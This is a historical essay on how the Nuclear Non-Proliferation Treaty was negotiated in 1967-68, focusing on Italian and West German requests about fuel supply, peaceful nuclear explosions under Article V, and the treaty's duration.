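Rome wanted an alternative to buying fuel from the Americans, so in March 1967 Italian nuclear scientists asked about a common European enrichment plant. Washington answered that the treaty would allow one under safeguards, but offered no help with the technology. The scientists also asked how other parties would punish violations. Washington replied that they might withhold nuclear supplies from a country that broke the safeguards rules, and might leave the treaty if that country acquired a bomb. Washington therefore had a reason not to guarantee fuel unconditionally, since supplies could be used to enforce the treaty as well as to reward countries for joining it.

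The Italians also asked about fuel for a warship, because they had planned a nuclear-powered supply ship for their navy. In June 1967 Fisher advised Rusk to answer with a letter and a technical memorandum, because he wanted to avoid anything resembling a secret exchange of notes, which might cause trouble when the Senate considered the treaty. The memorandum confirmed that the treaty did not deal with ship propulsion and so did not prohibit the supply of fuel for it.

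The Italians objected to the last sentence of the memorandum, which said that the explanation concerned only the treaty and not other considerations affecting a possible American supply. An Italian diplomat, Rinaldo Petrignani, asked the Americans to delete it. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they assured him that the sentence did not prejudice any decision, but kept it. The Italians therefore had confirmation that the sale would be legal, but no commitment from anyone to make it.

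The question came up again in March 1968, when press reports from Geneva claimed that the treaty would ban fuel for warships. One report quoted Foster as calling a nuclear submarine a "weapon". The US government publicly denied that there would be a ban and said that the safeguards in Article III would not cover fuel for naval propulsion, because they applied only to peaceful activities. Italy never built its ship, but Australia relies on the exemption for the nuclear-powered submarines that it agreed in 2021 to acquire with American and British help. Critics fear that other countries could use the exemption to keep weapons-grade uranium away from inspectors.

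### Fanfani's fissile material plan

Fanfani presented his most ambitious proposal in person in Geneva on 1 August 1967, three weeks before the superpowers submitted their draft. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1967), it would have required the nuclear powers to regularly transfer an agreed quantity of the fissile material they produced to non-nuclear countries that had signed the treaty. The buyers would pay less than the market price, with part of the money going to the producers and part to United Nations funds for developing countries.

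Fanfani hoped the transfers would put a brake, "even a modest one", on the arms race, because uranium or plutonium that went to Italian or Indian reactors could not go into American or Soviet warheads. He also hoped that cheap fuel would compensate countries for giving up nuclear weapons and, because only signatories would receive it, give them a reason to join the treaty. He left open whether the agreement should be part of the treaty, linked to it or separate, and suggested that the treaty's inspection rules could cover the material.

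The American delegation in Geneva called the plan an expensive "bribe" for joining the treaty, complained that the United States would probably pay more than the Soviet Union, and dismissed the speech as a "grandstand play" for the non-aligned countries. Washington agreed that the plan was disadvantageous on balance but wanted to avoid offending the Italians. The Soviet delegation also disliked the plan but preferred to let others block it.

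The delegation had a point about the cost, since the nuclear powers would have sold at a discount and then given up part of the receipts. The effect on the arms race would have depended on how much material they supplied, which Fanfani did not specify. The United States already had so much weapons material that President Johnson had ordered cuts in production in 1964, so it could have supplied a modest amount without making fewer warheads. But the idea of turning weapons material into reactor fuel was sound. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it as fuel for American power stations. That was a commercial sale between two nuclear powers, though, with no special terms for countries that had renounced the bomb.

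### The Italian supply amendment

On 20 February 1968, along with amendments on the treaty's duration and on review conferences, Italy proposed adding a paragraph to guarantee the supply of "source and special fissionable materials or equipment" for peaceful purposes. In the treaty, source material mainly means natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium. The Italian proposal was more specific than Mexico's "duty to contribute" of the previous autumn, which was a general duty to help with nuclear development.

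Washington objected that the Italian paragraph conflicted with Article III. In the second paragraph of that article, every party agrees not to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. The Italian paragraph would have assured supply without repeating this condition. A buyer could then have argued that the treaty entitled it to fuel even without accepting inspection.

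Adding words such as "in conformity with Article III" would have solved that problem. The United States considered redrafting the paragraph but decided this would be redundant because Article III already said that safeguards must not hamper the international exchange of nuclear material and equipment. This was a weak answer to the Italian request, since a promise that inspections will not obstruct trade does not oblige anyone to trade. The Americans had rejected Mexico's wording because it could create an open-ended obligation, and a guarantee of fuel would have carried the same risk. However, the history released by the U.S. Department of State does not give this as a reason for rejecting the Italian text.

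Foster instead gave a public assurance that the undertaking in Article IV to cooperate in peaceful uses covered the supply of nuclear materials, and that the essential purpose of the Italian amendment had therefore been achieved. Italy could cite this statement later, since lawyers can use the negotiating record to interpret an unclear treaty. But it was only one co-chairman's interpretation, and Article IV required cooperation only from parties "in a position to do so".

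The Italians were not satisfied. On 12 April the American embassy in Rome reported that they approached the treaty like a dose of castor oil and hoped to promote their amendments in the General Assembly.

In the Assembly at the end of May, the co-chairmen revised the second paragraph of Article IV so that all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials as well as information. Until then the article had covered only the exchange of information, as in an American draft published by the National Security Archive, and material and equipment had appeared only in Article III.

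Italy had asked for the same goods three months earlier, but the co-chairmen wanted votes in the Assembly and probably did not change the text mainly for Italy. Yugoslavia, for one, had told the United States in April that the article should spell out the nuclear powers' obligations more fully.

The new wording also avoided the conflict that the Americans had seen in the Italian paragraph. A party that facilitates the "fullest possible" exchange can still refuse to export when its plants have no spare capacity or when the export would lack safeguards, which Article III makes illegal. The wording covered the items Rome had asked for, but the parties promised only to facilitate their exchange, not to assure supply.

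### How the promises held in the 1970s

West Germany and Italy both joined European projects to enrich uranium. The Treaty of Almelo, which West Germany signed with Britain and the Netherlands in March 1970, set up a joint enrichment business that became Urenco. Urenco used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed and need far less electricity than diffusion. Its first plants were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, and a German plant opened at Gronau in 1985. Italy joined Eurodif, a French-led company founded in 1973 to build a large diffusion plant in southern France.

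Urenco also showed why Washington had been reluctant to spread the technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and the country used them to make material for nuclear weapons.

The AEC tested the first of Rusk's conditions in July 1974, when it stopped signing new enrichment contracts because customers had booked all the capacity of its plants. It also told some foreign customers with existing contracts that they would receive the fuel only if the US government allowed the reuse of plutonium in reactors, which would reduce demand for enriched uranium. Brazil was one of these customers, and the decision helped push it towards its 1975 agreement with West Germany. German electricity companies bought part of their enrichment from the Soviet Union, which Bonn had suspected in 1967 of wanting to use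 the treaty against German industry.

Politics caused the next interruptions. In January 1977 Canada stopped uranium shipments to the European Community for about a year, until the Community accepted stricter conditions. In March 1978 President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Congress wanted the United States to have a veto over the reprocessing of fuel it had supplied, which the agreement with Euratom did not provide. The act required exports to stop unless Euratom agreed within 30 days to discuss new terms. The Community missed the deadline, mainly because France objected, and the United States issued no new licences for exports to the Community from April until July, when the Community agreed to talks. American presidents extended an exemption for Euratom every year from 1980 until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

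By 1978 West Germany and Italy had ratified the treaty and accepted its safeguards. Congress nevertheless passed an act reopening supply terms that both countries had expected to last until 1995. The act did not clearly break Rusk's promise, because he had made it subject to American law. European and developing countries complained that the act was contrary to Article IV, but the article gave them no means of stopping it.

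Rusk's letter named the supplier, the service and the customer, and Brandt could use it within days. For an electricity company that needed fuel in three years' time, it was much more useful than Article IV's general undertaking to facilitate exchange. But the letter expressed the policy of one administration and did not bind later Congresses. Article IV has bound every supplier in the treaty for more than half a century and would be very hard to amend, but it does not specify how much fuel a customer will receive, or from whom.

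Part-ownership of an enrichment plant made West Germany's fuel supply more secure. The "inalienable right" in Article IV of the treaty, together with the American answer to the Italian scientists, made it difficult to argue that Urenco, the joint enrichment company, was illegitimate. But each partner in a joint plant has a say over its exports. In 1978 the Dutch parliament held up Urenco's plans to supply fuel for the German reactors in Brazil because it wanted stronger controls on the plutonium they would produce.

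Governments tried again to agree on general guarantees in an IAEA committee on assurances of supply, which met from 1980 to 1987 but failed to reach a consensus. The nearest thing to Fanfani's plan came in 2019, when the IAEA filled a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. A country that is keeping to its safeguards agreement can buy from the bank at market price if a political dispute has cut off its normal supply.

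## Peaceful nuclear explosions (Article V)

Article V concerns nuclear explosions for civil engineering and mining, which many engineers in the 1960s expected to become routine. Neither West Germany nor Italy had ever needed such an explosion, but Bonn asked for treaty language on what one should cost. Article V is the only article of the treaty that deals with a price.

### What the engineers hoped to dig

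The idea came from physicists at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, who outlined it in a 1956 letter to the AEC. The AEC set up Project Plowshare the following year. According to Scientific American, the programme aimed to create canals, harbours and mountain roads, and to release natural gas from underground reservoirs. Its leading advocate was Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. "If your mountain is not in the right place, drop us a card," he said, as quoted in Nautilus' *Edward Teller Tried to Move Mountains with Nuclear Bombs*.

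Plowshare's first big plan was an artificial harbour in north-western Alaska. An early version called for four 100-kiloton bombs and two one-megaton bombs. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.) A smaller, later version used five. But people living nearby opposed the project, biologists warned about fallout, and the AEC shelved it in 1962.

Peaceful nuclear explosions were attractive because they promised cheap excavation. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the Geneva talks, reproduces prices that the AEC published in 1964. They ran from about $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosion to $600,000 for a 2-megaton one, which gave 200 times the energy for less than twice the price. Two megatons of TNT would have cost about $200 million. Nuclear explosives were also compact. A 25-kiloton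 device fitted into a borehole less than a metre wide, while the equivalent TNT would have needed a chamber 30 metres across. The published prices covered the device, its assembly and its firing, but customers would have paid separately for safety studies, site preparation, transport and drilling.

Engineers could place a charge near the surface, where it would throw out earth and leave a crater, or so deep that the blast stayed underground. Canals and harbours required cratering explosions, which the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground ones that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. In December 1968 the AEC fired a 35-kiloton cratering charge called Schooner in Nevada, and sampling stations in Canada detected the radioactivity. A long canal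 would have needed thousands of times as much explosive. Deep explosions to release gas or oil raised no such legal problem, and Plowshare gradually turned to those.

### A canal to the Qattara Depression

The largest scheme with a German connection was in Egypt. The floor of the Qattara Depression, a basin in the Western Desert, lies as much as 133 metres below sea level. Engineers proposed to bring water from the Mediterranean down through turbines into the basin. The desert sun would evaporate the water, so the flow could continue indefinitely.

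Friedrich Bassler, a West German hydraulic engineer, led the planning from the mid-1960s and prepared a study for the economics ministry in Bonn. His first power station was to produce 670 megawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear stations West German electricity companies had just decided to build. A second stage would add 1,200 megawatts, and a pumped-storage plant would add another 4,000 at peak demand.

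Conventional digging looked too expensive, so Bassler proposed to sink 213 boreholes and explode a 1.5-megaton charge in each, about 320 megatons in all. Even at the AEC's 1964 price for a 2-megaton device, the charges would have cost less than $130 million. A note that the IAEA circulated gave the canal's length as 75 kilometres. *Excavation of a Qattara Canal in Egypt* simulated the craters by computer, using a route of about 73 kilometres and explosions of roughly 200 to 1,750 kilotons. Surveyors had drilled holes at four places near the route, the deepest to 701 metres, to learn what kind of ground the charges would have to move.

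This work shows what a German company could gain without owning a nuclear device, but most of it dates from the 1970s, so it cannot show that Bonn had Qattara in mind when it negotiated in 1967. According to Shaker, West Germany was among the first countries to take an interest in selling the services around an explosion, such as feasibility and safety studies. In 1968 a French and a Belgian maker of chemical explosives also formed a joint venture with the El Paso Natural Gas Company to advise on nuclear blasting and carry it out. All such businesses needed a nuclear power willing to supply the nuclear explosive at a reasonable price.

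### Why a digging charge counts as a bomb

A nuclear charge for moving earth works in the same way as a nuclear bomb. Both bring fissile material together fast enough for a chain reaction to release a great deal of energy before the device blows itself apart. A good digging charge should leave little radioactivity, so it must get most of its energy from fusion, which makes it harder to design than a simple bomb. A country that can build such a charge can therefore also build a bomb.

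The American government nearly left peaceful nuclear explosions out of the treaty. In February 1966 Foster noticed that the definition of "nuclear weapon" had been left blank in his instructions. There had been hints that India might test a device and call it peaceful, and he wanted to prevent that. Fisher told the British, Canadians and Italians that the treaty would be an empty shell unless it banned peaceful nuclear explosives too. Lord Chalfont, the British disarmament minister, thought this unfair to countries without nuclear weapons and suggested a ban on all nuclear tests instead. Fisher considered a purely scientific definition that would cover nuclear explosives used for excavation without mentioning them, but thought it disingenuous. The Americans left the definition blank for the time being.

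In May he argued, in a memorandum quoted by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that a country that exploded any nuclear device, whatever its purpose, would have joined the nuclear club "for all practical purposes", and that its neighbours would react as they would to a bomb. That July Pakistan accused India of planning such a test. On 9 August Fisher told the Eighteen-Nation Committee that the treaty should cover peaceful devices and that the nuclear powers should carry out explosions for other countries once the technology was ready, keeping custody of each device until it went off. Roshchin called the speech "thorough, accurate and forceful".

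Articles I and II therefore cover "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", but the treaty defines neither term. This worried countries with advanced research programmes, because a runaway reactor can release energy very quickly and some fusion experiments explode tiny pellets of fuel. In March 1968 the United States told Japan that the ban applied to explosive devices and not to reactors or controlled fusion experiments.

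In its declaration on joining the treaty, West Germany described an explosive device as one designed to release a large amount of nuclear energy within microseconds, in an uncontrolled way and with shock waves. Italy stated in its own declaration that if technical progress produced a peaceful explosive different from a nuclear weapon, the ban on making and using it would no longer apply. Italy could say this without challenging the treaty, because the United States had justified the ban by arguing that no such difference existed.

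### The price of a service

West German ministers at first disliked the ban. On 10 January 1967 Brandt told the American ambassador, George McGhee, that it would widen the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. A month later, in Washington, he showed little concern about it. By then the Americans had said they were willing to provide explosions for others, and Bonn turned to the terms on which they would do so. Instructions to the German embassy in Washington that February called for treaty language on arrangements for peaceful explosives. In March the Americans agreed in principle to address the price in the preamble.

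The Italians were less specific. In January Rusk and Foster told their ambassador, Sergio Fenoaltea, that special arrangements could be made to provide peaceful nuclear explosion services. In April, after seeing the revised draft, an Italian diplomat asked for more clarification on the subject.

The price mattered because only a few governments could ever offer the service, and only Washington and Moscow were working seriously on it. Both had spent heavily on research and could have passed on as much of that cost to customers as they liked. Asking for a fair price was also less politically risky for Bonn than asking for the right to make its own devices. After Adenauer's promise of 1954, a request to build something indistinguishable from a nuclear weapon would have confirmed Soviet accusations.

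Brazil and India wanted the right to make peaceful nuclear explosives themselves. Brazil had joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which was meant to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, and held that it allowed members to make peaceful devices. Foster and the Mexicans disagreed. Foster said the treaty would allow such a device only if it could be told apart from a weapon, which was impossible. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* record Brazil's complaint that the NPT offended its sovereignty and hindered its development of peaceful explosives. They also show that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, opposed the NPT mainly because of China and Pakistan and wanted to keep open the option of making nuclear weapons. This made India's interest in peaceful devices hard to separate from the weapons option politically as well as technically.

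### From the preamble to an article

On 21 March 1967 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Committee five principles for a future service:

- The nuclear powers would offer explosions once these proved technically and economically feasible, and would keep control of the devices.
- Customers could apply through an international body in which non-nuclear countries took part.
- Costs would be as low as possible and would leave out research and development.
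- All parties to the test ban treaty would consult on any amendment needed to allow feasible projects.
- Nuclear and non-nuclear countries would work out the conditions together.

Both superpowers wanted to settle these questions in a separate agreement. On 25 April Foster gave Roshchin a draft with a passage on cost for the preamble, which he explained was meant to induce non-nuclear countries to give up such devices. The August draft kept the subject in the preamble, which merely declared the parties' intentions, and few committee members were satisfied with that. On 19 September Mexico proposed an article requiring the nuclear-weapon states to provide the service.

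Britain objected, since it had no programme of its own. Its delegate said on 10 October that the Mexican wording might oblige his country to develop a service for others that it neither wanted nor could afford. That month the Americans produced an alternative that kept the words on price and placed a weaker duty on all parties. The Soviets supplied wording that let a customer deal directly with a nuclear power instead of going through an international body. The result appeared as Article V in the draft of January 1968.

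Shaker reports that every member of the committee welcomed the article, but Sweden proposed formal amendments in February. The Swedes wanted the benefits to go to all countries, whether or not they joined the NPT. They also wanted to leave room for a complete ban on nuclear tests, with a special agreement on peaceful explosions, without having to amend the NPT later. The co-chairmen left Article V as it was in their joint draft of 11 March.

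They gave way in May, when they needed votes in the General Assembly. Mexico, working with Colombia and Chile, obtained a stronger verb, international observation of the explosions, and a promise of early negotiations.

| Point | August 1967 | January 1968 | Final text, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the treaty | Preamble | Article V | Article V |
| Commitment | A declared intention | Each party will "cooperate" | Each party will "take appropriate measures" |
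| Charge for the device | As low as possible, without research and development | Same | Same |
| How to obtain the service | "Appropriate international procedures" | A direct deal or an international body | An international body under a special agreement, or a direct deal |
| Talks on the details | None promised | None promised | To begin "as soon as possible" after entry into force |

The wording on price that West Germany had wanted stayed in every draft, and Mexico moved it from the preamble to a binding article. But the article offers only "potential benefits" from "any" peaceful applications, so it does not oblige anyone to develop the technology. It also covers only the charge for the device, so suppliers can set their own terms for everything else.

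### A service that nobody received

No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V. Governments could not agree on which countries were entitled to one. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to serve only members of the NPT. Mexico wanted to include any country that had given up nuclear weapons by treaty, which would have covered members of the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. Brazil and India argued that every member of the IAEA should qualify.

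The AEC nearly undermined the American position by studying whether to blast out a harbour in north-western Australia with nuclear explosives. In February 1969 Senator William Fulbright asked whether it was not "a little odd" to choose a country that had not signed the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, answered that the harbour would be an American experiment rather than a service. The harbour was never built.

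Negotiations on the special agreement did not start as promised. In 1974 Mexico recirculated the American and Soviet statements of 31 May 1968 on the subject in a working paper listed in the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (1974). The IAEA held technical meetings, and in 1975 its board set up an advisory group that met five times and wrote a long report, but no agreement followed.

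Meanwhile the technology was failing in the United States, which had promoted it. Between 1967 and 1973 American engineers fired nuclear charges in three gas fields, but the gas was slightly radioactive and no company wanted to sell it to households. The official commission studying a new canal across Central America reported in 1970 that nobody had shown nuclear digging to be feasible. One proposed route through Panama would also have displaced about 30,000 people. Plowshare's budget fell from $13.7 million in 1970 to $1 million in fiscal year 1977, and the United States carried out no peaceful explosions after 1973. The Soviet Union continued until 1988. Its program of about 120 explosions, all on Soviet territory, put out burning gas wells, created storage caverns and helped geologists map the earth's crust.

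India discredited peaceful nuclear explosions politically when it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called this a peaceful experiment. In January 1975 it presented the results to an IAEA meeting in Vienna, alongside papers on engineering projects. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who directed the work, admitted in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and India tested more bombs in 1998. These events confirmed Fisher's 1966 argument, at least for India.

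In 1976 the superpowers ruled out the biggest projects by agreeing to limit any single peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, including those they carried out in other countries. They left the question of larger explosions for later. Each of Bassler's charges for Qattara would have been ten times the limit, and even the smallest charge in the computer study was above it.

States at the NPT review conferences were slow to give up on peaceful nuclear explosions. At the first conference, in 1975, the chairman noted that very few delegations were ready to rule out benefits completely. The 1985 conference recorded that nobody had demonstrated any benefits and that the IAEA had received no requests for services related to such explosions since the previous conference. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty banned all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China had held out for an exception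 until June of that year, then accepted a clause that lets a later conference consider one if no party objects. The test ban has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. But in 2000 the NPT review conference agreed to interpret Article V in the light of the test ban, which left the article with no practical use. It remains in the treaty because the NPT is so difficult to amend.

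### What a worthless benefit was worth

Bonn's request for the price clause was reasonable at the time. In the late 1960s American officials expected commercial use of nuclear explosions within a decade or so, and in 1979 Shaker still quoted a scientist's forecast that nuclear digging would probably be standard by the end of the century. If these forecasts had come true, a customer without the clause would have had to accept whatever terms Washington or Moscow set. The request also took little bargaining effort, since the Americans already meant to offer the service cheaply.

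The clause had some political value before anyone could test it, because it addressed the complaint that the ban on explosives would give the nuclear powers a commercial monopoly. This made the treaty a little easier to defend at home. The United States gave up almost nothing in return. It promised to share something that did not yet exist, and had no obligation to offer a substitute if it never did.

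Many countries told the Geneva committee that they regarded the service as compensation for renouncing nuclear explosives, and for them this was a poor bargain. West Germany and Italy lost nothing of civil value by renouncing the explosives, because a German device for excavation would have been as useless as an American one. The right to make such devices, which Brazil and India insisted on, was valuable only to a country that wanted nuclear weapons.

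Article IV has lasted better than Article V because its drafters did not tie it to a particular technology. In 1968 they had light-water reactors and gaseous diffusion in mind, but the same wording now also covers centrifuges and later reactor designs. Article V promised only peaceful nuclear explosions at a favourable price, so states had nothing left to claim under it when that technique failed.

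## How long the treaty should last

In 1967 West Germany and Italy both asked for the treaty to run for a fixed term. Article X, paragraph 2 instead required the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide by majority whether it would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. With a fixed term, governments could have dropped Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions, when they renewed the treaty. The article is still there although no country wants such explosions any more.

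Nothing in the treaty's text would have ended it automatically in 1995, so popular accounts are slightly wrong when they describe it, as they often do, as a 25-year treaty that its members later made permanent. West Germany first asked for a term of five or ten years, and Italy for 15. The figure of 25 came from an American estimate of the shortest term the Soviet Union would accept.

### From five years to a thousand

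The American draft of early 1967 set no end date for the treaty and allowed withdrawal only in emergencies. Japan was the first to object, asking in a note of December 1966 that each member be able to re-examine its position and withdraw after perhaps five years.

West Germany followed on 8 March 1967, when, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Ambassador Knappstein asked Fisher to consider limiting the treaty to five or ten years. Fisher replied that this would amount to a moratorium, and that suspicions would grow as the end date drew near. Bonn had also suggested letting a majority of the parties terminate the treaty after five or ten years, which Washington also rejected later that month. Under that proposal, the treaty would have continued until a majority chose to end it, rather than lapsing unless governments renewed it.

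Just before the superpowers submitted their draft on 24 August, Italy said it wanted the treaty to last 15 years, subject to renewal. Its ambassador in Washington, Egidio Ortona, told Rusk that unlimited duration caused his government serious concern. He said that if countries without nuclear weapons bound themselves for ever, it would imply a political disparity between them and the nuclear powers. Rusk replied that, judging from his discussion of the treaty with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in June, the Soviet Union would probably not accept less than 25 years. In September the Italian president, Giuseppe Saragat, said that the treaty should run for 20 years.

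Meanwhile, Roshchin told Foster several times that summer that the treaty should last 1,000 years, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, said the same on 4 October. According to ACDA's account of the October conversation, Foster learned from it that Moscow had not seriously considered the question. The two versions are consistent if "1,000 years" was a way of declining to discuss the matter, and within three weeks members of the Soviet delegation were talking about 25 years.

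| Date | Who | Proposal or position |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 | Japan | A chance to reconsider and leave after a fixed period, such as five years |
| 8 March 1967 | West Germany | A term of five or ten years |
| August 1967 | Italy | 15 years, renewable |
| Summer 1967 | Roshchin | 1,000 years |
| September 1967 | President Saragat | 20 years |
| 24 October 1967 | Italy | X years, renewed for every party that does not give notice |
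| 24 October 1967 | Soviet delegates, speaking personally | Nothing under 25 years is worth considering |
| 2 December 1967 | United States | A conference after 25 years, after which each party may leave |
| January 1968 | Soviet Union | A conference after 25 years, which decides by majority |
| 8 February 1968 | Spain | 20 years |
| 20 February 1968 | Italy | A right to leave every 25 years |

### The German demarche of 5 October 1967

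By the autumn Bonn feared that its requests were getting lost. Washington had left some of them for other countries to raise in Geneva, and few had done so. On 5 October Georg von Lilienfeld, the second-ranking diplomat at the German embassy, therefore made a formal request, or demarche, to Eugene Rostow, an under secretary of state. He asked the United States to work more actively for the points that Bonn considered essential. A telegram from the U.S. Department of State (1967) to its embassy in Bonn lists the eight problems in his instructions:

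- protection of countries without nuclear weapons against nuclear blackmail
- a limit on the treaty's duration
- a better balance of rights and obligations among the parties
- the wording of the safeguards article
- protection of West Germany against Soviet defamation
- the treatment of East Germany, which Bonn still called the Soviet Zone
- the binding nature of the interpretations that Washington had given Bonn
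- the defence and unification of Europe.

Rostow said the United States was "not inflexible" on duration. It preferred not to sponsor an amendment but would not object if others did. He suggested the Germans approach other delegations in Geneva. The Soviets seemed opposed to a limited term, though their position might not be final. He thought the outcome would depend on how much support the idea found in the committee. He also mentioned the North Atlantic Treaty as a possible model. That treaty has no end date, but any member could leave on one year's notice once it had been in force for 20 years.

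Rostow was more concerned about timing than about the treaty's duration. That day the United States was giving its allies a paper on the safeguards article, and he wanted them to respond quickly to a shift in the Soviet position. He warned that there would be an outcry against Germany if the General Assembly closed without having received a complete draft.

Von Lilienfeld ended the conversation by returning to duration. He said the German attitude to the treaty as a whole would depend mainly on how this issue was resolved, and that the other issues were secondary and could easily be settled.

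The second half of that statement is hard to take literally, because the "secondary" issues included safeguards, on which Bonn was seeking European support for an amendment that same month, and nuclear blackmail, which it went on raising until the treaty was finished. But Bonn had a good reason to put duration first. Most of the German worries were about things that might happen later, such as a Soviet diplomat misusing the text, inspectors stealing secrets or the alliance breaking up. Nobody could write a clause against every such danger, but a government that knew it could leave after ten years would not have needed one.

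### Caracciolo's amendment

Unlike West Germany, Italy had a seat on the disarmament committee in Geneva and could argue its case there. On 24 October its delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, gave the only speech at a meeting that lasted 20 minutes. The Italian Senate had voted the previous Thursday in favour of concluding a treaty and improving the draft. The foreign minister had given the senators a list of improvements, which included more flexibility on duration, amendments and withdrawal. Caracciolo left most of the list aside and concentrated on the sentence in the August draft that gave the treaty unlimited duration.

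Caracciolo's amendment, printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967), gave the treaty a term of X years. The treaty would then renew automatically for every party that had not given notice at least six months before the term ended. Caracciolo left the number of years open so that other delegations could express a view, but said it should not exceed the usual term of treaties that do not set up institutions. He called the plan a compromise between an unlimited treaty and a fixed term, because the treaty would always remain in force for those who did not denounce it.

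He made three arguments against a treaty of unlimited duration. First, he said it was "not the lot of man to pledge eternity", and few treaties had survived even one generation unless they created an institution. Governments would not believe a promise to last for ever, so making one would weaken the treaty. Second, he argued that future generations would live in a very different technical setting, and that a treaty unable to adjust to it might burst like an iron corset. He preferred a corset of steel, which is more flexible. Third, he said that some countries might run into constitutional difficulties if they signed a treaty with no time limit.

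The constitutional argument was the weakest. Caracciolo did not name a country whose constitution made a treaty of unlimited duration difficult, and Italy was hardly one. Both Italy and West Germany had ratified the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which has unlimited duration, in 1964. Italy's constitution allows limits on sovereignty for the sake of peace only on equal terms with other states, but that would be grounds for objecting to an unequal treaty of any duration.

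He was partly right about technology. The treaty's drafters were wrong about peaceful explosions, and they could not foresee how much centrifuges would lower the cost of enrichment. The amendment procedure is too difficult to use, so the parties have had to deal with such changes through political declarations and export guidelines. But the treaty has survived, and it was less rigid than he suggested, because the draft already let a country withdraw in an emergency.

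The United States began arguing against a short term in February 1967, after Italy proposed that countries without nuclear weapons should be able to leave after the first review conference if there had been no progress on disarmament. Rusk said that a five-year treaty would produce "eight-month pregnancies" and a number of new nuclear powers. He meant that no country close to a bomb could be sure what the others would do when the treaty ran out, so several would start work early. A week later, the United States told Italy in a message that unless governments could expect the treaty to go on restraining everyone, some might decide that they could protect themselves only by leaving it and joining the competition.

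Caracciolo agreed that too short a term would be harmful, because countries needed time to become converted to nuclear disarmament. A term of 15 or 20 years would certainly have been safer than one of five, but it would only have made the dangerous period before expiry less frequent. American intelligence thought that West Germany could make enough material for a weapon within two years, so even under a 20-year treaty its neighbours might have started to worry in about the eighteenth year.

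His notice rule would have made that moment worse. A party that wanted to leave had to give notice at least six months before the term ended. If a country let the deadline pass and then learned that a hostile neighbour had given notice on the last day, the treaty would bind it for another term unless it could use the emergency clause. A cautious government might therefore give notice just to keep the option of leaving, and its neighbours, expecting this, might do the same.

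Neither side's argument refuted the point Ortona had made to Rusk. The treaty required most countries to give up nuclear weapons for good, but required five others only to negotiate about theirs. A date on which the first group could leave would have given the five a reason to make progress before then. In its February message to Rome, the United States answered that countries should join because non-proliferation served their own interests, and should not seek "compensation" in the form of disarmament. That is a reasonable argument for joining, but it does not explain why the commitment had to be permanent.

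### Two American options

The American delegation in Geneva had started working on a compromise before Caracciolo spoke. On 21 October it sent Washington two options, both based on a 25-year period.

Under one proposal, a review conference would decide by majority vote whether the parties had the right to denounce the treaty after 25 years. The delegation thought a majority would almost certainly refuse if the treaty was working well. It also expected the Germans and Italians to realize that the proposal would not let a government decide for itself to leave.

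The second gave each party what the delegation called a real right to denounce the treaty after 25 years. A government would have to decide in light of the discussion at a conference, which should make arbitrary action less likely. The delegation thought that this would win support in West Germany, Italy and possibly Japan, while containing proliferation for the foreseeable future. Holding the conference first would also have solved much of the problem with Caracciolo's notice rule, because governments would have learned something of one another's intentions before deciding.

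On the day of the Italian speech, members of the Soviet delegation told the American delegate Samuel De Palma that they personally saw some merit in deciding on extension after a suitably long period. They set two conditions, both of which the final text met: the period should be at least 25 years, and a country that left at the end of it should still have to use the ordinary withdrawal clause.

The US government did not decide until the end of November, partly because its officials disagreed about what to tell the allies. On 9 November John Leddy, the assistant secretary of state for Europe, advised Rusk to inform Ortona that the United States would support a duration clause in principle. ACDA's acting director, Archibald Alexander, advised against it. He feared that the allies would then expect to approve any wording, which could delay the treaty further.

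Rusk first told Ortona that duration could wait until the draft had been to the General Assembly and come back to Geneva. Ortona objected that Italy did not want the committee to accept other countries' amendments first and leave duration open. Culver Gleysteen, an ACDA official, then joined the meeting and explained that the plan was actually to finish the treaty, including amendments, by 30 November. Rusk concluded that, on that timetable, they should deal with duration as soon as possible. He told Ortona that the United States had a commitment to look at it seriously.

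On 17 November the delegation in Geneva recommended starting with the second option, the individual right to leave. It thought Moscow would prefer the first option but saw a "fair chance" that the Soviets would go further. Much would depend on whether they believed a limit on duration was necessary to bring in West Germany, and on how hard the United States was willing to push. The American mission to NATO agreed for a different reason. It feared that Washington might not protect the allies' interests in the safeguards article as well as it had hoped, and wanted to satisfy the Germans and Italians on duration.

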